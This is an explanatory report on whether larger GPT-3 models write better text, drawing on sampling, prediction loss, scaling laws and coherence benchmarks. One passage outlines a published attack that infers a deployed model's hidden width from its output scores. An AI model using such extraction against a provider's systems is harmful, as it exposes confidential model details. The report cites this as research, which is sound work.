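# Do larger GPT-3 models write more coherent and more creative text? The evidence from scaling studies

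## The eight GPT-3 models and the claim that larger ones write better

GPT-3 is a family of eight language models that OpenAI trained and described in 2020. The largest has 1,400 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the family, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that the largest model "improves the quality of text generation and adaptability over smaller models". In its documentation, of which the site dao-ai hosts a copy, OpenAI also recommended the largest model to customers for "creative content generation", saying it would give the best results. The last prices on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page are $20 per million tokens of text for the largest model and 40 cents for the smallest one on sale.

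Even the largest GPT-3 model is weak by current standards. It can handle software tasks that take a person about 9 seconds, while the best later model can handle tasks that take a person more than 17 hours, according to *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of models. The GPT-3 models are still useful for studying the effect of size because OpenAI trained all eight in nearly the same way and published the details.

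### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, and a GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of a word. In training, the program predicts each token in a very large body of human writing from the tokens before it, then adjusts its parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure favors a consistent argument or a good plot only where it helps to predict what a person wrote.

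GPT-3 writes one token at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats. It never goes back to revise. Each prediction uses at most the last 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words.

Whoever runs the model decides how random the draw is, and the commonest control is temperature. The last layer of the model gives every token i in the vocabulary a score z_i, and a formula with the temperature T in it turns the scores into probabilities:

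p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1, sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones make unlikely tokens more probable. Suppose that after "She left the keys on the" a model gives "table" a probability of 0.5, "counter" 0.3, "roof" 0.15 and "theorem" 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, "table" rises to about 0.68 and "theorem" drops below 0.01.

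Top-p sampling excludes unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales those probabilities and draws the next token from the set. With p at 0.9, for example, a sentence about where someone left the keys could continue with "table", "counter" or "roof" but not "theorem". The set ranges from very few tokens when one continuation is highly probable to many when the probability is spread widely. A repetition penalty, the other common control, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

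These settings change the prose a great deal. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019), which proposed top-p sampling, printed sample texts produced under different rules. Sampling from the full set of probabilities produced the text that was hardest to understand, including an invented word, "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. Text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from a fixed number of top tokens became repetitive. Top-p sampling did better, though its text confused whales with birds. If a small GPT-3 model and a large one are run at different settings, differences in their writing may therefore come from the settings as well as from model size.

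### Eight sizes, one body of text

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and its width is the number of values that represent each token between layers. Brown and colleagues gave these figures for the eight models. The last column lists the names under which OpenAI sold four of them.

| Model | Parameters | Times the size of the one above | Layers | Width | Sold as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
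| GPT-3 Small | 125 million | – | 12 | 768 | – |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350 million | 2.8 | 24 | 1,024 | ada |
| GPT-3 Large | 760 million | 2.2 | 24 | 1,536 | – |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3 billion | 1.7 | 24 | 2,048 | babbage |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 2.1 | 32 | 2,560 | – |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 32 | 4,096 | curie |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 billion | 1.9 | 40 | 5,140 | – |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 billion | 13.5 | 96 | 12,288 | davinci |

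(The 5,140 is probably a slip for 5,120, since the paper also gives that model 40 attention heads of 128 units each.)

OpenAI trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens from the same mix: about 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% pages collected by following links, 16% books and 3% English Wikipedia. The models also had the same 2,048-token window and training algorithm. The set is therefore close to a controlled experiment on size, because more or better training text can't explain why the 13B model might write better than the 1.3B model.

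The eight models are not a perfect test of the effect of size, because their training settings also differed. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, fell from 0.0006 for the smallest model to 0.00006 for the largest. The batch, the amount of text behind each update, grew from half a million tokens to 3.2 million. Since the total amount of text was fixed, the smallest model had roughly 600,000 updates and the largest 94,000. Brown and colleagues chose these settings because larger models can typically use bigger batches but need smaller learning rates.

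The models also differ in shape, meaning the number of layers and their width. The 350M, 760M and 1.3B models all have 24 layers but differ in width, while the 175B model has more than twice the layers and width of the 13B model. OpenAI chose the shapes to suit its hardware, relying on earlier work in which shape had little effect on prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text. Loss figures cannot show whether shape has an equally small effect on the quality of the prose.

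The effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of computation. The smallest model took 2.6 petaflop/s-days to train (one such unit is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second) and the largest took 3,640. When the amount of text stays fixed, computation rises in step with size, so comparing these models shows the effect of increasing both together. OpenAI also reported only one model of each size. Two models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, might differ somewhat in how well they write, and we can't tell from this set by how much.

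### The models that outsiders could test

Most researchers outside OpenAI knew GPT-3 through its API, a paid service that lets programs send text to a model and get a continuation back. The API offered four models, ada, babbage, curie and davinci, but OpenAI did not at first give their sizes. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, inferred the sizes by running the models on tests from the GPT-3 paper and comparing their scores with the published ones. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, ada scored 43.4% against a published 43.6% for the 350M model. Babbage scored 54.5% against 54.7% for 1.3B, curie 68.5% against 67.4% for 6.7B, and davinci 78.1% against 78.9% for 175B. Curie's match is the loosest, but on another test curie and the 6.7B model both had a perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, of 4.00. EleutherAI called the evidence suggestive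 rather than ironclad.

Later evidence supports it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to measure a model's width from outside. A model computes its token scores by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix, and the length of that list is the model's width. The scores for thousands of different prompts therefore vary in only as many independent directions as the list has numbers. By counting these directions, the researchers found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which match only the 350M and 1.3B models in the family. OpenAI's index of its models, as quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, gives davinci 175 billion parameters, curie 6.7 billion and babbage 1 billion, but leaves out ada. The same thread cites a research paper that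 had ada at 2.7 billion, babbage at 6.7 billion and curie at 13 billion. Those figures are wrong, so any study that relied on them plots its results against the wrong model sizes.

Outside studies of the original GPT-3 models can compare at most four sizes, and the gaps between them are wide. Davinci, for example, is about 26 times the size of curie. Researchers can no longer repeat those studies through the API because OpenAI shut down all four models on 4 January 2024. The replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, are different models despite their names.

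The original four are base models, meaning they learned to predict text and had no further training. OpenAI writes in its documentation for *davinci-002* that base models "are not trained with instruction following". They continue the text they are given, sometimes as the wrong kind of document. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story, it often produced replies, as if the sentence were a tweet.

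OpenAI also released versions of these base models with post-training, meaning further training on instructions, demonstrations or human preferences. The post-trained versions have names that contain "instruct" or begin with "text-", as in text-davinci-001. Two later models, text-davinci-002 (unrelated to davinci-002) and text-davinci-003, also have names beginning with "text-", but they belong to the next series, GPT-3.5, which started from a newer base model. Post-training methods varied too. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and its comments collect what OpenAI had disclosed about them. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. It trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to prefer.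 The post's author had spent months discussing text-davinci-002 in the mistaken belief that it was also trained with reinforcement learning.

This matters for the ranking because customers saw the post-trained models as a series ordered by size. *GPT-3 models*, a post by a user on a Microsoft support forum (Chris, January 2023), listed the current models as text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 is presumably the largest, but it is also the only one from the GPT-3.5 series, with a newer base model and newer post-training. If it wrote the best stories of the four, size might have had little to do with it.

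### Fluency, coherence and creativity

"Writes better" can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each. One is fluency, which is grammatical, natural wording within a sentence. "The ferry were late because storm, it had came over the harbour since morning" is not fluent, even though a reader can understand it.

Text is coherent when its sentences fit the prompt and one another. This passage is grammatical but incoherent: "Ines had never set foot on a boat. She was glad to be back at sea, and her brother, an only child, waved from the pier." Noticing the contradictions requires comparing several statements, which gets harder for both readers and models as the statements get further apart.

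Creative text must be both new and good. Asked to open a story about a lighthouse, a model might write "The old lighthouse stood alone on the cliff, and every night its keeper thought of the wife he had lost to the sea." This is fluent and coherent but not new, since thousands of people have written something like it. Another model might write "The lighthouse filed its taxes in herring until the stairs agreed to be Thursday." Probably no one has written that before, but few readers would want to read on.

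The last example also shows why a model can become more coherent without becoming more creative. The likeliest continuation is usually a conventional one, so a model that gets better at predicting it may produce fewer contradictions but more clichés, such as the widowed lighthouse keeper. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect, with fewer clichés but more contradictions. A single rating of "quality" can hide these changes in coherence and creativity.

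### A trend or a strict order

The claim that larger GPT-3 models write better also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that quality rises with size on average, so a line fitted to the results for all eight models slopes upward. The strong reading, the expected ranking, is that each model writes better than every smaller one, which has to hold for all 28 pairs of models. If two models adjacent in size are in the wrong order, the strong reading is false, but the average trend barely changes.

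The uneven steps in size make the strong reading harder to test. The 1.3B model is only 1.7 times the size of the 760M model, so any improvement in the writing may be smaller than the ordinary disagreement between readers. A study that finds no difference between these two models has not shown that they write equally well. The 175B model is 13.5 times the size of the 13B model, a step that covers more than a third of the family's whole range on a logarithmic scale. A clear win for the 175B model over the 13B would support the trend, but it would be little help to someone choosing between the 2.7B and 6.7B models. Both readings are also about averages, and because each text comes from a series of random draws, a small model will sometimes beat a large one on a given prompt.

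### OpenAI's own account of the prose

Brown and colleagues supported their statement about text quality mainly with an experiment in which people tried to tell machine-written news articles from real ones. They were more guarded when describing the largest model's limitations, writing that overall quality is high but that samples still sometimes repeat themselves in meaning within a document, "start to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages", contradict themselves, and occasionally contain sentences or paragraphs that do not follow from what came before.

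All of these are failures of coherence, not of grammar or wording. The authors based this account on their own reading, without counts, and covered only the 175B model, so it cannot show whether the smaller models had the same faults more often. Length is clearly part of the problem. Some of the problem may come from the 2,048-token window, which is the same for every model in the family, regardless of size. OpenAI also released unfiltered samples from the largest model, and a copy of its repository page at Ecosyste.ms gives their length as 2,048 tokens, with a temperature of 1 and top-p at 0.85. Those texts fit inside the window, so its limit cannot explain any contradictions in them.

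The paper has much less evidence on creativity. The closest it comes is four poems in the style of Wallace Stevens, generated at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9 after a few prompts were tried, and printed without selection. All four came from the largest model, and the paper includes no ratings of them and no poems by the smaller models for comparison.

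## Prediction loss: the theoretical case for the ranking

OpenAI published no poems by the smaller GPT-3 models, but it measured how well all eight models predict human text, and the larger ones predict it better. A language model writes by sampling from its own predictions, so if those predictions come closer to what people would write, its text should too. Part of this argument is a mathematical identity, and the rest depends on which mistakes a model stops making as its predictions improve.

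### Loss and perplexity

To measure prediction, researchers take a text that the model did not see in training and look up the probability it assigned to each actual token, given the ones before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like", and its score depends on how probable it made "chocolate". Its surprise at a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, one with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61, and a certain one costs nothing. Loss is the average surprise over a text of T tokens:

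L = −(1/T) Σ_t ln q(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t, and q is the model's probability for it. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 2 nats means a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Loss also measures compression. Software can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits, and Greene (2026) shows in *Compression and Intelligence* that the number of bits needed per token is the loss in different units. Any regularity in human writing can save bits, from the spelling of "chocolate" to the fact that characters rarely speak after they die.

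### How loss relates to the text a model writes

Let p stand for the frequencies with which people actually continue a text, and q for the model's probabilities. Averaged over human writing, the loss splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of human text, which is how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly.

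Suppose a model predicts the next word after "She left the keys on the" and gives "table" a probability of 0.5, "counter" 0.3, "roof" 0.15 and "theorem" 0.05. In this example, people write "table" 60% of the time, "counter" 30%, "roof" 10% and "theorem" never. The entropy of people's choices is then 0.90 nats and the model's average loss is 0.97, so the divergence is 0.07. No model can average less than 0.90 here, because people don't always choose the same word.

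The entropy is the same for every model tested on the same text, so any difference in loss between two GPT-3 models is a difference in divergence. When both models sample from their full probabilities at a temperature of 1, the one with the lower loss produces text that is closer to human writing, as measured by this divergence.

Divergence is asymmetric, though. It rises steeply when a model gives a low probability to something people do write, but hardly at all when a model gives a little probability to things nobody would write. If 5% of a perfect predictor's draws were replaced with nonsense, its loss would rise by at most 0.05 nats per token, but only about 4 in 100,000 of its 200-token passages would be free of nonsense. A small difference in loss can therefore accompany a large difference in the quality of the prose. Top-p sampling would remove much of the nonsense without changing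 the loss, so it can also hide some of a weaker model's disadvantage.

The measure can also penalize a model for a harmless quirk. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable, as Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

### The power law and GPT-3's own loss curve

Researchers at OpenAI had worked out how loss falls with size before the company released GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the ones that only represent vocabulary and word position. When there was enough text and training time, the loss of a model with N parameters followed a power law:

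L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The shape of the model mattered far less. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The researchers also tested the models on other kinds of text, including books and Wikipedia, and found that loss there fell as loss on web pages fell, with a roughly constant gap between them. A model that gets better at predicting web pages should therefore get better at predicting novels.

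Brown and colleagues extended the test well beyond those sizes with GPT-3. They plotted the loss of its eight models, plus six very small ones with as few as 100,000 parameters, against the computation used in training. The power law held over two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure. They raised the worry that the improvement came only from "modeling spurious details of our training corpus", and answered it with the larger models' gains on a wide range of language tasks. Most of those tasks have short, checkable answers, so the gains make the worry less serious but don't show that the larger models write better stories.

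Nobody has derived these laws from first principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between experiments.

### Expected losses for the eight models

A power law without a floor must fail eventually, since it would take the loss below the entropy of human text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that includes a floor, using more than 400 training runs. For N parameters and D tokens of training text it is:

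L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the entropy of text. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. D is 300 billion tokens for every GPT-3 model, so the third term is always 0.25 nats and only the second changes with size.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Expected loss (nats) | Perplexity | Fall in loss per doubling of size, from the model above |
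|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2,400 | 2.66 | 14.3 | – |
| 350M | 857 | 2.45 | 11.6 | 0.14 |
| 760M | 395 | 2.33 | 10.3 | 0.10 |
| 1.3B | 231 | 2.26 | 9.6 | 0.08 |
| 2.7B | 111 | 2.19 | 9.0 | 0.07 |
| 6.7B | 45 | 2.13 | 8.4 | 0.05 |
| 13B | 23 | 2.09 | 8.1 | 0.04 |
| 175B | 1.7 | 2.00 | 7.4 | 0.02 |

The formula gives a strict order, as the strong reading of the claim requires, but the gains shrink quickly as the models grow. Sixty percent of the family's improvement comes between the 125M and 1.3B models. The jump from 13B to 175B is the largest increase in size between neighboring models, yet it lowers the loss by only about 0.09 nats. If prose quality followed loss in a simple way, readers would notice the most improvement among the small models, which few people used for writing.

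GPT-3's actual losses differ from these estimates because Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, also reconstructed the data and found that the published formula did not fit it adequately. Their corrected version is 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366. It changes little for GPT-3, giving about 2.69 nats for the smallest model, 2.01 for the largest and the same 0.09 drop between 13B and 175B. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) has a third set of constants, for a web dataset called C4, which give a drop of 0.08 between those two sizes.

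The older work predicts a much larger gain from the 13B model to the 175B. Kaplan and colleagues also published a formula that combines model size with the amount of text. With their constants, the expected loss is about 1.98 for the 13B model and 1.73 for the 175B, a difference of 0.25 nats. The formula has no minimum loss, so it leaves large models more room to improve. All four versions rank the eight models in the same order, but their estimates of the largest model's gain over the next largest differ by a factor of three.

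The 175B model also lies far outside the range of the later fit. Hoffmann and colleagues used models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and the largest fixed amount of computation they compared was about a hundredth of what GPT-3 175B used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well such a formula extrapolates by fitting it to the runs in the same data that used less computation, then predicting runs that used 50 times as much. The formula predicted poorly, and its errors grew as the difference in computation increased.

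A small difference of 0.09 nats per token adds up to about 17 nats over 200 tokens, or roughly 140 words. On average, the larger model would therefore assign a human-written passage of that length more than ten million times the probability that the smaller model does. This does not establish whether a reader would notice the difference.

Theory can't settle that question from the other direction either. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how accurately anyone could tell two sources of text apart. If the divergence over the whole text is K nats, accuracy is at most ½ + ½√(K/2). The Hoffmann formula puts the largest model's loss 0.31 nats per token above the floor, so K passes 2 nats after about 6 tokens, and from there on the limit is 100%. For anything longer than a phrase, the inequality can't show whether GPT-3's text looks human, so researchers have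 to ask readers.

### When a smaller model overtakes a larger one

The tokens-per-parameter column of the table shows that OpenAI trained the smallest model on 2,400 tokens for each of its parameters and the largest on fewer than two. For the 175B model, limited size adds only 0.06 nats to the loss and limited text adds 0.25, so training on more text could have lowered the loss much more than making the model bigger.

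OpenAI had reason to train this way, since Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that size and text should grow equally. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which the earlier experiments had lowered on the same schedule however long the training run was. This made short runs perform worse than they could have, and so understated what a model can learn from less text. By their main estimate, a 175B model should train on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 used.

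They tested this with two models that used the same amount of computation. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Their formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On the Pile, a large collection of different kinds of text, Chinchilla predicted every part better than Gopher did. On a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher.

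The comparison isn't perfectly clean. Chinchilla used a better training algorithm and a slightly different tokenizer, and having seen more text, it may have met more of the test material in training. But it also beat Gopher on most tests where such leaks are less of a concern, including all but four of 62 tasks in the BIG-bench collection. (One of the four was detecting dark humor.)

The Hoffmann formula also predicts that a 13B GPT-3 model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens would match the 175B model's loss with a third of the computation. The 760M model could never match it, because its loss would not fall below 2.08 nats even with unlimited text. Since OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, the smaller ones should not catch up with the larger ones. The ranking by size is therefore partly a result of how OpenAI trained these models, and it doesn't apply to models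 from elsewhere.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured one property of the models' own writing, its toxicity (insults, threats and the like). They generated 25,000 samples from Chinchilla without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. Toxicity is not a measure of coherence, and a good predictor of web text ought to be about as toxic as the web, but Chinchilla's lower loss did not come with better writing on the one quality they measured.

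### Why the last reductions should concern coherence

A loss figure shows how much a model's predictions improved, but not which ones. The best-known argument about which ones improve comes from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Branwen argues that a model in training first learns the patterns that improve the most predictions. It learns which letters and words are common, then how words combine into phrases and grammatical sentences. These patterns affect nearly every token, so a small model can learn them, and they account for most of the early fall in loss.

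The remaining errors are harder to remove and affect fewer tokens. Branwen's examples include a model that predicts ice cream will melt in the freezer and one that is inconsistent about whether a character is alive or dead. To remove the last errors, a model must follow cause and effect, keep track of who knows what in a scene, and choose words that lead toward an essay's conclusion. If Branwen is right, the larger GPT-3 models should differ from the smaller ones mainly in coherence, since all but the smallest are already fluent.

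Just a few wrong tokens can make a text incoherent. In the passage about Ines and the boat, the words "back" and "only" cause both contradictions, and the other 25 or so words are fine. If one token in 100 depends on keeping the facts of a story straight, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token in those places from 0.1 to 0.8, its loss falls by 2.08 nats on each of those tokens but by only 0.02 nats per token on average. Four such tokens in 100 would account for the entire expected difference in loss between the 13B and 175B models.

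The larger model's loss would also fall by 0.09 nats if it made every token 9% more probable, for example by knowing more names and set phrases, and its plots might be no better. Average loss can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to look at the tokens that depend on distant context. Tests such as LAMBADA do this by having a model supply the last word of a passage.

Brown and colleagues have some indirect evidence that larger models use context better. They gave the models examples of a simple task, removing random symbols from a word, and counted correct answers as they added more examples. The larger models gained more from each added example, and the researchers saw a similar pattern across many other tasks. Coherence also requires using earlier text to decide what comes next, although keeping a plot consistent over a thousand words is a very different problem from cleaning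 up a word.

### Combining skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a more formal argument linking loss to ability in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They model each piece of text as drawing on a few skills chosen at random from a long list, such as using irony, resolving a pronoun or reasoning about cause and effect. Each piece comes with questions that test whether a reader has understood it. They assume that a model's error rate on those questions follows its excess loss, which is the part of its loss above the entropy of human text.

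Since the skills occur in random mixtures, each one turns up in many texts, so a model that makes few errors overall can't be failing badly at many skills. The same reasoning applies to pairs of skills, triples and so on. Arora and Goyal proved that, under their assumptions, a model with half the excess loss is as competent at pairs of skills as the original model was at single skills. With a third of the excess loss, it reaches that level on triples. Under the Hoffmann formula, halving the excess loss takes roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

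The model doesn't need to have seen each combination of skills in training, and it couldn't have seen most of them. A list of 1,000 skills allows about 8 trillion combinations of five, while GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion tokens. If the theory holds, lower loss would bring a limited kind of novelty as well as coherence, because the model could combine familiar skills in ways that no training text does.

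For GPT-3, the Hoffmann formula gives an excess loss of 0.97 nats for the smallest model and 0.31 for the largest. The ratio is about 3, so the largest model should handle three skills together about as well as the smallest handles one. Between the 13B and 175B models, the ratio is only 1.3. These predictions depend heavily on the loss floor, which is subtracted to get the excess loss and which nobody can observe directly. With the corrected floor of 1.82, the ratio for the whole family rises to about 4.5, even though the expected losses barely change. The assumption that texts mix skills at random is also doubtful, because some skills tend to occur together in real writing, as legal argument does with formal definitions far more often than with slapstick.

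*Skill-Mix* (2023), by Yu, Kaur, Arora, Goyal and colleagues, tests this ability. Each model is given a topic, such as gardening, and k skills picked at random from a list of about a hundred. The model must write a few sentences on the topic that show all k skills. Two language models, whose marks the researchers spot-checked, grade the text on each skill and on whether it makes sense. The task therefore requires both coherence and an unusual combination of ideas.

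GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, while most of the other models did poorly with three or more. From how often the skills occur in ordinary text, the researchers calculated that GPT-4 was probably producing combinations that weren't in its training data. This fits the theory, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of size, because all the models were chatbots with post-training and came from different companies with different data. Falcon-180B-Chat did worse than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which has fewer than half as many parameters. The study didn't include the GPT-3 base models, so it's still unknown how many skills each of them can combine.

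### What a perfect predictor would write

The case for creativity has a further limit, because even a model with zero divergence would only match the novelty of human text, not exceed it. Its samples would be statistically indistinguishable from that text, with original images, clichés and contradictions all occurring as often as they do when people write. The human text here is the training mix, more than 80% of which is web pages, so an unprompted sample would more likely resemble a product description or a forum post than a good short story. A prompt can steer the model toward better writing, but it still predicts what people would plausibly have written next.

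The Hoffmann formula attributes 1.69 of the largest model's 2.00 nats of loss to entropy, the part of human writing that no predictor could foresee. This part includes a novelist's least expected choices. A model can lower its loss by estimating more accurately how often people make each kind of choice, but not by making better choices.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to more clichés. At a temperature of 1, a good predictor has to reproduce the variety of human writing, including rare choices, or its loss goes up. Extra clichés come mainly from lowering the temperature. So the theory gives no reason to expect the 175B model to be less varied than the 13B model at the same settings, or more inventive than the people whose writing it learned from.

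### The loss records of 2026

AI companies seldom publish the losses of their commercial models, but two did in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use perplexity as a common measure for progress and for safety standards, and released OpenAI's figures. They cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, so they don't include the GPT-3 family.

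OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The cause is open to dispute and may not be model size. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that loss then fell faster because accumulated research and unused computing power took effect at once.

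Code has strict syntax and few of the surprises that matter in fiction, so these numbers don't directly measure how any model's prose changed. They are probably still relevant to it, though. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 openly available models on recent code, web text and miscellaneous material. The three sets of results correlated strongly, so models that predict code well also tend to predict ordinary web writing well.

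The newer records show more clearly that models can become more capable with little change in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved enormously. The blog attributes nearly all of that progress to post-training and to models that reason before they answer.

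Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but identifies three drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by altering how they train a model or format the test, and a cap on loss could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

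In the article's examples of the first drawback, three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have losses of about 0.904 and 0.902 but score 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes this gap in scores largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores only 137. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the reverse mismatch, a sudden fall in OpenAI's loss with no matching break in trend on two capability indices. METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

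These drawbacks affect the base GPT-3 models less than the post-trained versions. The eight base models had no reinforcement learning and share a tokenizer and a training mix, so their losses are about as comparable as losses can be. But a loss measured on davinci before post-training can't show how well text-davinci-001 writes.

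## Automatic tests of coherence across model sizes

Three tests in the GPT-3 paper focus on the few tokens that make a passage coherent, which average loss doesn't separate from the rest. In each test, a model has to identify the word or ending that fits the preceding text. A computer can score the answers, and Brown and colleagues gave the tests to all eight models.

### LAMBADA, HellaSwag and StoryCloze

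LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when that word depends on the whole passage. In one item, a woman with a torch tells Chris there is a step cut in the rock about fifty feet ahead. They hurry toward it, and she raises the torch and says there is in fact more than a … The missing word is "step". A reader who saw only the last sentence might as easily guess "dozen" or "few". Researchers report accuracy, the share of passages completed correctly, and perplexity on the missing word.

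HellaSwag offers four continuations of a story or a set of instructions, only one of which is correct. One item describes a woman and a girl making cake pops in a kitchen. In the correct continuation, they bake the cake pops, then frost and decorate them. In one of the wrong ones, they put frosting on the cake while they are still putting it in the pan. The wrong answers were selected because language models, but not people, mistake them for correct. People get 95.6% of the items right, while guessing would get 25%.

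StoryCloze gives the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and two possible endings to choose from. In one example, Bob arrives at a gas station with an empty tank and an empty wallet, the cashier offers to pay if he comes back later with the money, and Bob drives home grateful. In the two endings, he either believes that there are good people in the world or reflects on how unfriendly the world is. Random guessing would score 50%.

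On HellaSwag and StoryCloze, the researchers score the model on endings supplied by the test rather than on text it writes. They compute the probability it gives to each ending, adjust for length, and count the most probable ending as its answer.

### Scores for the eight models

These are the scores when the prompt contains no worked examples, a condition that researchers call zero-shot.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy | HellaSwag accuracy | StoryCloze accuracy |
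|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 18.6 | 42.7% | 33.7% | 63.3% |
| 350M | 9.09 | 54.3% | 43.6% | 68.5% |
| 760M | 6.53 | 60.4% | 51.0% | about 72% |
| 1.3B | 5.44 | 63.6% | 54.7% | 73.4% |
| 2.7B | 4.60 | 67.1% | 62.8% | 77.2% |
| 6.7B | 4.00 | 70.3% | 67.4% | 77.7% |
| 13B | 3.56 | 72.5% | 70.9% | 79.5% |
| 175B | 3.00 | 76.2% | 78.9% | 83.2% |

Every model beats every smaller one in every column, as the strong reading of the claim requires. The closest result is on StoryCloze, where the 6.7B model leads the 2.7B by half a point, or about nine stories out of 1,871. Luck could explain a gap that small. Outside tests found the same order, at least among the models that OpenAI sold. When EleutherAI ran LAMBADA through the API, ada scored 51.6%, babbage 62.4%, curie 68.5% and davinci 74.8%.

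The gains shrink as the models grow, much as the theory of loss predicts. On HellaSwag, each doubling of size adds nearly 7 points between the 125M and 350M models but only about 2 between the 13B and 175B models. That last increase in size adds 8 points because it covers almost four doublings.

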